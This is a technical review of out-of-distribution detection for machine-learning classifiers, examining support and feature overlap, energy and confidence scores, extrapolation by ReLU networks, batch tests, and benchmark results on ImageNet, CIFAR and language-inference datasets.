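If the ID and OOD supports are more than one unit apart, a detector can accept every input within one unit of a training input and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training inputs fill the ID support. On a number line where the ID support is at most 100 units wide, about 3,700 training inputs keep the expected false-alarm rate below 1%, whatever the ID distribution. If the support can be arbitrarily wide, no fixed number of training inputs guarantees that rate for every ID distribution.

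The guarantee is much less useful for images. The same calculation in 3,072 dimensions gives a training-set size more than 11,000 digits long. This figure is for the worst case, and real images are far less varied, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why detectors work on them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the supports may be well separated in a trained network's feature space, which usually has fewer dimensions than the images.

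Smooth densities make detection easier when the supports are disjoint. If the ID distribution P has a smooth density, that density must fall gradually to zero before it reaches the OOD region, so little ID mass lies near the boundary. The detector can then estimate the ID density and accept inputs where it is high enough. A density threshold provably works in this setting, which fits Zhang and colleagues' view that better density models could solve the problem if the supports are disjoint. If the OOD density is smooth instead, little OOD mass lies close to any ID input, and the detector can accept small regions around the training inputs.

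### Whether real datasets overlap

*ODD* (2025), a method for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data, roughly measures overlap using a small classifier trained to distinguish the old data from the new. The paper acknowledges that a proper measure would require accurate densities for both datasets, which are hard to estimate in many dimensions.

The error of any existing detector is an upper limit on the smallest possible error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs and 1.2% of photographs from a set of unfamiliar plants. Its average error is (5% + 1.2%)/2 = 3.1%, so the two sources share at most about 6% of their probability mass.

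Other test sets seem to overlap with ImageNet much more, but often because of labelling mistakes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets researchers had used as OOD data for ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of those classes and left out unclear cases.

| Test set labelled OOD | Share of images with an ImageNet-1k object |
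|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole classes. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1k has a "hay" class. Others affect single images, such as a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background, since "orange" is an ImageNet-1k class. A detector that accepts the image because it recognizes the oranges is right, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake. On Species, a detector that accepts 95% of images with ID objects would have an FPR@95 of about 54% even if it rejected every other image. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of the Species images counted as one strong detector's mistakes contained ID objects.

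Selecting test images because a model fails on them can make the problem worse. ImageNet-O, for instance, consists of images on which a ResNet-50 classifier was highly confident. A classifier can be confident because the image really does show an ID object, so some supposedly overconfident predictions on OOD images are correct predictions on ID images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar effect in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to misclassify, an estimated 36% of which have a wrong label.

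True overlap requires images that could have come from either source even if every label were correct, so mislabelled images are not evidence of it. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives some plausible candidates. Violins are an ImageNet-1k class and violas are not, but the two are almost impossible to tell apart unless they appear side by side. Many pictures of a "basin" could equally well be pictures of a "lakeside". The paper's example of "aqualung" and "scuba diver" is different because nearly all the aqualung images show a diver wearing one, which makes both labels correct.

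Such pairs need not cause much error overall. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ID images shows a violin, 1 in 100 OOD images shows a viola, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two instruments. If the distributions don't otherwise overlap, the best detector flags every image of either instrument as OOD and is wrong only about the violins. The shared mass is 0.1%, and the smallest error is 0.05%. But for someone who only needs to separate violins from violas, the smallest error is 50%.

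Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to avoid ambiguous cases. They started with ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1k classes, along with any broader or narrower versions of them. They also removed all organisms, whose categories overlap in irregular ways. They then compared 13,831 pairs of related classes and removed images that looked mislabelled, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. This cleaning removes true overlap along with labelling mistakes, so the benchmark cannot measure how much overlap a deployed system would encounter.

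ImageNet-1k also contains images that don't belong to any of its classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no object from the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 images that the relabelling had not assigned to a class. They identified 655 as OOD and 962 as ID, and could not decide on the other 980. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labelled "electric ray".

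These 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. They are OOD by subject, but they came from the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet. If "distribution" means that process, then ImageNet's distribution gives such images positive probability and overlaps slightly with sources of unfamiliar objects. This doesn't show that CIFAR-10's collection process could have produced images of house numbers, which look much less like its intended subjects.

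Detectors do very badly on the 655 images, mostly for reasons other than overlap. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested SigLIP2, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. With only the names of the ImageNet-1k classes, its best score accepted 71.8% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. When they also gave it the correct names of the OOD classes and flagged images that matched those names better, it accepted only 6.0%. This second result is optimistic because the names came from the test images themselves, but it suggests that most of the images are distinguishable in principle by a detector that, unlike the ordinary one, has information about Q.

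### Judging a batch of inputs

The smallest-error formula applies to decisions about one input at a time. If several inputs are known to come from the same source, a detector can combine them. For the Gaussians with means 0 and 2, the best test flags a batch if its average is above 1. Averages vary less in larger batches, so their two distributions overlap less, and the error falls from 15.9% for one input to 2.3% for four and 0.13% for nine. With means of 0 and 0.2, the smallest error falls from 46% for one input to 0.13% for 900.

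Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a recent test of this kind. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model that builds a complicated distribution out of simple ones by adding and multiplying them. Each node in the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables, and the model's structure makes many averages exactly computable. Their test, HLD, works as follows:

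1. Train a circuit on ID data.
2. For each input in the batch, record the likelihood at selected nodes, and average these values over the batch.
3. Measure how far the averages lie from the values that the circuit predicts for ID data.
4. Flag the batch if the distance exceeds a threshold, which also comes from the circuit and needs no further ID data.

They tested HLD on five tabular datasets, treating one class as ID and each of the others in turn as OOD, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The table compares it with their version of the typicality test:

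| Batch size | HLD: OOD batches flagged | HLD: ID batches flagged | Typicality: OOD batches flagged | Typicality: ID batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% | 35% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18% | 85% | 75% |

Testing inputs in batches reduces the error due to overlap. HLD is no better than guessing on single inputs but nearly perfect on batches of 100. However, false alarms on real ID data also become more common as batches grow, because the circuit is an imperfect model of P and larger batches make its errors easier to detect. If a model of a standard Gaussian puts the mean 0.1 too high, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 6% for batches of 10 and 89% for batches of 1,000. On full-resolution MNIST images, which are harder to model, HLD flagged 82% of ID batches of 1,000 as OOD.

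Batch tests also require all the inputs in a batch to come from the same source. A single unfamiliar photograph among 99 ordinary ones barely changes the batch average, so these tests are better at detecting a broken camera or a change of hospital scanner than occasional strange inputs.

Larger batches cannot fix the blind spots that Zhang and colleagues described either, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves a similar result for tests that use a single statistic. In the earlier example of an OOD source confined to two of the four quadrants, a test based on log-density would do no better than chance even with a million draws, while a test that checked whether the coordinates had the same sign would need only ten draws for a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

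## Whether the argument carries over to a classifier's logits

Most of the evidence so far concerns density models, and an argument about densities doesn't automatically apply to a classifier's logits. The claim that it does apply is repeated without an argument, and it comes from one sentence in the limitations section of a workshop paper on language models.

### Where the logit claim comes from

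Adila and Kang studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In their main experiment, they trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, whose sentences cover speech, fiction and government reports, and tested it on WNLI as OOD data. Each WNLI premise contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the hypothesis is a copy that replaces the pronoun with one of its possible referents. They used a third dataset, RTE, as OOD data in one further experiment and as training data in another.

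They wanted to know whether RoBERTa relies on the shortcut of predicting that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. This shortcut fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". For each pair, they measured the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, and correlated this share with the model's confidence. On WNLI pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis, the correlation kept rising during training and diverged from the correlation on MNLI. They took this as preliminary evidence that the model relies more on the shortcut with OOD inputs.

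Adila and Kang measured neither support overlap nor the size of the logits. They mention both only in the limitations section, where they write that a more careful choice of datasets would separate the ID and OOD distributions better. There they credit Zhang and colleagues with pointing out a problem that arises when OOD regions lie inside the support, namely "high logit values assigned to certain OOD samples due to model estimation error". Their introduction is more accurate, saying that the 2021 paper attributes the error to the combination of architecture and maximum likelihood training. The description in the limitations section places the error inside the support, whereas the 2021 paper places it outside, and refers to logits instead of densities.

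Adila and Kang suggest using datasets without overlap, which they expect would give more accurate confidence scores. This also conflicts with the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who think that CIFAR-10 and SVHN already have no overlap and developed their explanation for failures on pairs like this one.

Adila and Kang also use "confidence" in an unusual sense, to mean the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over training epochs. If there are two labels and the correct one gets 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 in three epochs, the confidence by this definition is 0.03, although the largest softmax probability is at least 0.95 each time. The claim in circulation is about overconfident mistakes, which therefore count as low confidence in their results.

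Overlap is more plausible for MNLI and WNLI than for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. MNLI includes fiction, and crowd workers helped to create the dataset. A worker could have copied a sentence and replaced a pronoun with a name, producing a WNLI-style pair. Such pairs may still be extremely rare in MNLI.

### Adding the same number to every logit

A classifier's training doesn't determine how large its logits should be. Let *c*(*x*) be any function of the input, and add its value to every logit:

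exp(*z*ₖ + *c*(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *c*(*x*)) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The factor exp(*c*(*x*)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, so it cancels and the probabilities don't change. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, doesn't change either, because it is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label.

Since *c*(*x*) can differ from image to image, two classifiers can agree on every probability and have the same loss while one gives its largest logits to CIFAR-10 photographs and the other to house numbers. But a density model's densities must add up to 1 over all inputs, so it can't raise the density of house numbers without lowering the density of something else.

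### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that does depend on the size of the logits:

negative energy = log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Adding 6 to each of the logits 4, 1 and 0 raises the negative energy from 4.07 to 10.07 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. An energy-based detector flags inputs with low negative energy. In one published example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image nearly equal confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Subtracting 5 from every logit of the CIFAR-10 image would lower its negative energy to 6.19, below that of the SVHN image, without changing either confidence.

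Liu and colleagues call the energy score "theoretically aligned" with the density of the inputs. The link goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who used the logits to define a density:

*m*(*x*) = Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) / *Z*

*Z* is the total of the numerator over all possible inputs. It is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by negative energy gives the same order as ranking them by *m*(*x*). *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) calls the energy score "provably aligned" with density after the same derivation, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also drops *Z* because it is constant.

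A constant *Z* doesn't make *m* a good estimate of the density of P. Any positive score with a finite total, such as an image's average brightness, becomes a density when divided by that total. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that shifting all of an input's logits by the same amount changes *m*(*x*) but not the classifier's predictions, and they added a second training objective to fit *m*(*x*) to the training images. Liu and colleagues applied the formula to ordinary classifiers, which have no such objective. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses the shift argument to show that energy need not reflect density.

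The energy of a perfect classifier can even rank inputs in the opposite order to their density. Suppose that half of the ID inputs belong to class A, a Gaussian with mean 1, and half to class B, a Gaussian with mean −1, both with variance 1. The exact probability of class A is 1/(1 + exp(−2*x*)). Logits of *x* for A and −*x* for B produce this probability, but so do *x* − *x*²/2 and −*x* − *x*²/2:

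| Input | Density of P | Confidence | Negative energy, logits *x* and −*x* | Negative energy, shifted logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 | 3.00 | −1.50 |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | 0.999994 | 6.00 | −12.00 |

With the shifted logits, negative energy equals the log-density plus 2.11, but with the simpler logits it rises as the density falls. The simpler logits also make *Z* infinite, so *m* is not a density. *Z* cannot be infinite for images, because their pixel values are bounded.

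Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of ID inputs, because it raises the logit of the correct label. The effect depends on how well the classifier already does. If a gradient step acted on the logits directly, it would change the negative energy in proportion to

*p*(correct label) − Σₖ *p*(*k*)²

A gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, taken in the logits, changes an image's negative energy in proportion to the correct label's probability minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, this difference is 0.085 if the first label is correct and −0.765 if the second is. Training therefore raises the negative energy of images that the classifier gets right and lowers it for clear mistakes. How common an image is under the training distribution P matters only indirectly, and the loss doesn't include images outside the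 training set.

Ordinary training also tends to produce logits like *x* and −*x*, which average zero. Most classifiers compute each logit as a weighted sum of the features in the last layer. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient steps leave the sum of the classes' weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) shrinks it towards zero. The logits of any input then average about zero. If they average exactly zero, a short calculation gives

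negative energy = −(1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*(*k*|*x*)

where *K* is the number of classes. The energy score would then contain nothing that isn't already in the softmax probabilities. It could still be a better detector than confidence, because it gives much more weight to differences among the unlikely classes.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, provides evidence that real networks come close to this. The weight vectors in their trained networks had similar lengths and pointed in evenly spread directions, so the vectors roughly cancelled out. Pearce and colleagues also explain what large logits indicate. A deep network keeps the features that distinguish its training classes and filters out the rest, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker or oddly combined features. They trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and scored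 about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had features that resembled those of digits. This connects logits to class features, but a common way of writing a 7 need not have stronger features than a rare one.

If energy did measure density well, it might also have the same problem with SVHN that density does. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, energy had an AUROC of 0.910 against SVHN, and softmax confidence had 0.919. On Grathwohl and colleagues' classifier, trained to make *m*(*x*) a density model of CIFAR-10, *m*(*x*) had an AUROC of only 0.67 against SVHN, and softmax confidence had 0.89. Confidence also did better than *m*(*x*) against CIFAR-100 (0.87 vs. 0.67) and CelebA (0.79 vs. 0.75). The two networks differ in other ways, but these results give no reason to think that energy works because it approximates density.

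Fine-tuning can give the energy score a clearer meaning. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers to have low energy on ID images and high energy on a collection of OOD images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the optimal negative energy under this objective increases linearly with the probability that an input is ID rather than from the OOD collection. For example, with target energies of −23 for ID inputs and −5 for OOD inputs, it would be 5 + 18 × that probability. This score depends on the ratio of the ID density to the OOD collection's density. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is the right quantity for detecting OOD inputs, but only those from sources that resemble the collection.

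Burapacheep and Li instead restrict the features to vectors of length 1 and assume a specific form for how each class clusters around a central direction. Under this assumption, a score like negative energy equals the log-density of the features up to a scale factor and an additive constant. However, their training loss rewards only correct labels. If the features in every class were, say, twice as common in one part of the space as the assumption implies, the label probabilities would be the same, but the score would no longer match the density.

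### Extrapolation outside the support

Without a link between logits and density, high confidence on OOD inputs needs a separate explanation, which depends on whether the input lies outside the support, in a sparse part of it, or in a region that P and Q share.

Outside the support, a density model has a correct value to estimate, which is zero, but a classifier does not. The probability of class *k* is *p*(*x*, *k*)/*p*(*x*), which is undefined there because both densities are zero. The network still returns probabilities, but they come from extrapolation, so calling the result an estimation error is slightly misleading.

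*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this extrapolation almost always ends in high confidence for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If all values of an input are multiplied by a growing number *t*, the input eventually stays in one region, where the logits change at a constant rate. If a two-class network's logits there are 0.3*t* and 0.1*t*, its confidence is 0.88 at *t* = 10 and 0.99995 at *t* = 50, regardless of how far away the nearest training example is.

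*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) showed that increasing a single feature can be enough to push a classifier's confidence towards certainty. The result requires that, in the final region, every logit responds to every feature and no two logits respond equally to the growing one. The motivation was medical data, where one measurement can be far outside its usual range. The paper also proved that several other uncertainty measures, including some that combine the predictions of many networks, approach a fixed value as the feature grows. That value need not indicate high confidence, but the measures stop reflecting how far the input is from the data.

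These theorems explain little about SVHN's images of house numbers, because SVHN pixels have the same range as CIFAR-10 pixels, so an SVHN image cannot be arbitrarily far from the CIFAR-10 images. The theorems don't cover RoBERTa either. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. RoBERTa's layer normalization keeps the logits bounded by rescaling the values inside the network. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 7 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.999.

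### Estimation error in sparse regions

Inside the support, every input has a correct probability for each class, and a classifier can get it wrong. This is most likely where training examples are scarce. If a region has a mass of 10⁻⁵ under P, the chance that none of 50,000 training examples falls in it is

(1 − 10⁻⁵)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

The region has a further 30% chance of containing exactly one example. Suppose 60% of the images in the region show cats and 40% show dogs. One example isn't enough to infer this split, and a network that fits the example closely may return a probability of 0.99 for that example's label. With no examples, the prediction depends on how the network generalizes from other regions.

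This is the best reading of the claim in circulation. It also explains how such errors could go unnoticed until OOD inputs arrive. A test set of 10,000 ID images contains 0.1 images from the region on average, so the mistake has almost no effect on measured accuracy. But if half of the images from an OOD source fall in the region, that half will get the faulty prediction. The error can go in either direction, so confidence will be too high in only some of these regions. This fits the claim's wording that only certain OOD inputs get high logits.

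The weakness of this reading is that support overlap does not help explain the high confidence, which comes from a lack of data. When a region contains no training examples, the training set looks the same whether the region's probability mass is 10⁻⁵ or zero, so the network behaves the same way in both cases. Whether the region belongs to the support determines whether a correct answer exists, but it does not affect the network's answer.

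More training data from the same source can fill the region only if the region lies inside the support. In that case, increasing the training set to 500,000 examples reduces the chance that the region stays empty from 61% to 0.7%.

### Overconfidence without estimation error

When P and Q overlap, a classifier that is exactly right about P can still be overconfident, because its training data never included inputs from Q. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, write the correct probability of class *k* as a mixture:

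*p*(*k*|*x*) = *p*(*k*|*x*, ID) × *p*(ID|*x*) + *p*(*k*|*x*, OOD) × *p*(OOD|*x*)

The weights follow from the earlier formula for the odds that an input is OOD. Suppose the exact classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, 10% of inputs are OOD, and *q*(*x*) is nine times *p*(*x*). The odds are (0.1 / 0.9) × 9 = 1, so the input is equally likely to be OOD or in-distribution. If OOD inputs never show a cat, the correct confidence in "cat" is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495.

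Meinke and Hein make a different assumption about OOD inputs. Their model has no label for "none of these", so it spreads the probability of OOD inputs evenly over the classes. With ten classes this adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, for a total of 0.545. The correct confidence depends heavily on how the two densities compare:

| *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) | Chance that the input is ID | Correct confidence if OOD inputs belong to no class | Correct confidence if spread over ten classes |
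|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.495 | 0.545 |
| 99 | 8.3% | 0.083 | 0.174 |

The classifier's confidence is 0.99 in every row, which is correct on ID inputs, and more training data from P would not change it. Overconfidence therefore does not require estimation error, contrary to the claim in circulation, because overlap alone is enough to make confidence too high. But this kind of overconfidence depends on the share of OOD inputs among inputs that look alike, which the classifier cannot learn from ID data.

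The argument also applies to the two-class Gaussian example. At *x* = 3, the exact classifier has a confidence of 0.998 in class A. If 10% of inputs come from an OOD Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1 and belong to neither class, the correct confidence is 0.38. The classifier can be overconfident in this way even when its logits have no error and are unrelated to density.

### Overlap in feature space

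Two sources can have disjoint supports as images but overlap inside a network. Suppose each input is two numbers, *a* and *b*. *b* is always 0 in ID inputs and always 1 in OOD inputs, while *a* has the same distribution in both. A detector that uses *b* can separate the two perfectly. Now suppose a linear classifier is trained on ID inputs, with labels that depend only on *a*. The weight on *b* always multiplies zero, so the training loss never changes it, and weight decay shrinks it to zero. The logits then depend only on *a*, so any detector that uses only the logits has an AUROC of 0.5.

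Li and colleagues' airplane, which shares the features that separate cats from dogs, is an example of the same problem. Since the network has discarded whatever else distinguishes an airplane, the airplane's features could equally have come from a cat. The mixture formula then applies, with *p* and *q* as the densities of features instead of images. A version of the claim about support overlap is therefore plausible for classifiers even if CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no images. A network can increase the overlap between two sources but never reduce it, because identical inputs always get identical features.

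Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the failure of softmax confidence is due to feature overlap. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on each of five datasets, with the other four as OOD data, and compared two scores. One was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the classifier is uncertain. The other was the density of the last-layer features under a fitted mixture of Gaussians. They attributed any improvement from the first score to the second to extrapolation, meaning OOD features that lie away from the training features but still on the confident side of a class boundary. They attributed the remaining distance from a perfect AUROC to feature overlap. In percentage points of AUROC, the losses were:

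| Training dataset | Extrapolation | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC of 0.893 that it reports implies 10.7, which also agrees with the mean.)

On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than extrapolation, though the reverse is true for the two greyscale datasets. The overlap figures are probably too high, because they include losses from every other flaw in the density score. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-fitted density. Even an exact density would not fix this, because it is not the best possible score. For the earlier Gaussians with means 0 and 2, the true density has an AUROC of 0.855, so this method would attribute 14.5 points to overlap,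 although the best detector loses only 7.9.

Pearce and colleagues also tested EfficientNet classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and found almost no overlap, with the density score reaching an average AUROC of 1.000 after rounding. They conclude that pretraining reduces the problem, possibly because the network learns more varied features. But each classifier then learned one task, such as recognizing satellite images, pets, flowers or diseased bean leaves, and its OOD images came from the other tasks. A bean leaf is much easier to tell from a satellite image than a CIFAR-10 photograph is from a CIFAR-100 one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of easier datasets.

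## How confidence-based detectors perform and which remedies help

Pearce and colleagues inferred feature overlap from a density fitted to ID features alone. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring it directly by training a detector on both ID and OOD images.

### How well the features separate ID from OOD images

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to distinguish ImageNet-1k images from images in an OOD dataset. Its inputs were the features that feed the last layer of a trained image classifier, and they tested it on held-out features. Although the oracle had access to OOD data that a real detector would not have, it could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD datasets. Against ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect even with features from the largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

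This shortfall is an upper limit on the loss from feature overlap, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. But if the OOD features formed a shell around the ID features, the oracle would do badly, while a curved boundary could separate the two perfectly. By the earlier bound on AUROC, a value of 0.95 is compatible with a shared mass of anything from zero to about 32%. The oracle also doesn't measure support overlap in input space, and neither do any of Li and colleagues' other experiments.

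Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle for a different reason. The features contained the necessary information, but the detectors were built from ID data alone, which was not enough to determine which part of that information to use. Li and colleagues compressed the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made the same model worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

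Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. A linear classifier trained on features from both datasets separated them with an AUROC of 0.953. Two detectors were fitted only to ID features, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other the distance to the nearest training examples. The better of the two had an AUROC of 0.635. Feature overlap can therefore account for at most 4.7 points of its shortfall from a perfect AUROC, and the remaining 31.8 points come from fitting the detector without information about where the OOD inputs are.

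Balachandran describes these findings as complementary to Li and colleagues' criticism, but the problem is sometimes negligible. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the gap between the supervised classifier and the best detector was 0.001. On most near-OOD pairs it was between 0.02 and 0.10, and on the hardest, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, it was 0.287. These last figures are rougher than the CIFAR-100 result because the supervised classifier used measurements of how the features change when parts of the network are switched off, while the competing detectors mostly used the features themselves. In one setting the supervised classifier did worse than a competing detector, although it was supposed to have more information.

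### What high false-positive rates show

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detection with 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, compared with 95% for guessing. The maximum logit, energy and entropy scores also averaged over 60%. Mislabelled test images, especially in Textures, explain part of these high rates.

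A detector can have a high FPR@95 even when the classifier's confidence on OOD inputs is low. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, report both quantities for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its mean confidence was 79.7% on ImageNet and 35.8% on iNaturalist, yet the detector accepted 52.8% of the iNaturalist images. Many ID images also get low confidence, so the threshold has to be low to accept 95% of ID images. The averages across 14 models therefore can't show how often the classifiers were overconfident. They also can't distinguish the three possible causes of high confidence: extrapolation outside the support, estimation error in sparse regions inside it, and overlap with the OOD source in the images or the features.

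A classifier can be right to have low confidence on an ID image. If an ImageNet photograph shows both a keyboard and a monitor, for example, giving each label a probability of 0.5 is not a mistake. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images that show objects from several classes, and logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is good evidence for the wrong-measure explanation, because uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to whether an input is OOD. It doesn't identify any cause of high confidence, since the failure here comes from justified low confidence on ID images.

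ResNet-50 was as confident on many images from the "Striped" class of Textures as on ID images, and all the logit-based scores did about as well as chance at separating this class from ImageNet. Extrapolation could explain this if the striped images produced features in an empty area far from any class boundary, as could feature overlap if the same features also occurred in training images. An oracle trained on this one class could help to decide between these explanations, but Li and colleagues' results for Textures as a whole cannot.

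Two smaller experiments point more clearly towards feature overlap:

- A small network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence that it had for real trucks.
- A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a two-dimensional plot, the dogs' features lay almost entirely on top of the cats' features.

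People can usually tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, so the images contain information that the second network seems to have discarded. But the plot leaves out most of the feature dimensions, where a linear oracle might still have found a difference.

The language experiment is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on MNLI with an ID accuracy of 96.3%, on two other datasets. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR@95 was between 0.950 and 0.957, no better than guessing. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR@95 is above 0.92 in the main text but 0.826 to 0.884 in the detailed table. SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so BART may have been confident because it could label the inputs correctly. That would still be a failure to detect a new source, but not overconfidence. The inputs may also overlap,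 as with MNLI and WNLI, but the experiment didn't measure this.

If estimation error in sparse regions causes the overconfidence, confidence would fall when the classifier gets more in-distribution training data from those regions. The experiments with ImageNet and BART kept the training data fixed, so they can't show whether this is the cause.

### Near and far OOD data

Researchers call OOD data "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it doesn't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 usually counts as near and SVHN as far. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, compared several training losses on these pairs, using five networks with different random seeds for each loss. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence, with the standard deviation across seeds:

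| Training loss | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.861 ± 0.005 | 0.882 ± 0.032 |
| Focal loss | 0.861 ± 0.006 | 0.873 ± 0.040 |
| Brier loss | 0.866 ± 0.002 | 0.933 ± 0.005 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 0.870 ± 0.001 | 0.943 ± 0.013 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, far data was barely easier to detect than near data. Results on SVHN varied much more between seeds, and Zhan and colleagues report that some of the networks labelled house numbers with high confidence. A classifier that had learned the exact label probabilities would give the same answer with every seed, at least inside the support, so the variation suggests extrapolation or estimation error. The near-OOD results hardly changed with the seed or the loss, as one would expect if the networks all relied on features that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images share, although this doesn't prove that they did.

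For ImageNet, the usual near datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO, a cleaned test set from Bitterwolf and colleagues, and the usual far datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Three papers from late 2026 report standard scores on them: *Mining the Shadows* (2026), *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) and *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). Average AUROCs were:

| Score | Results from | Near | Far |
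|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | *Mining the Shadows* | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Confidence | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Confidence | *Don't Replace, Complement* | 0.783 | 0.823 |
| Energy | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | 0.816 | 0.922 |
| Energy | *Don't Replace, Complement* | 0.648 | 0.526 |

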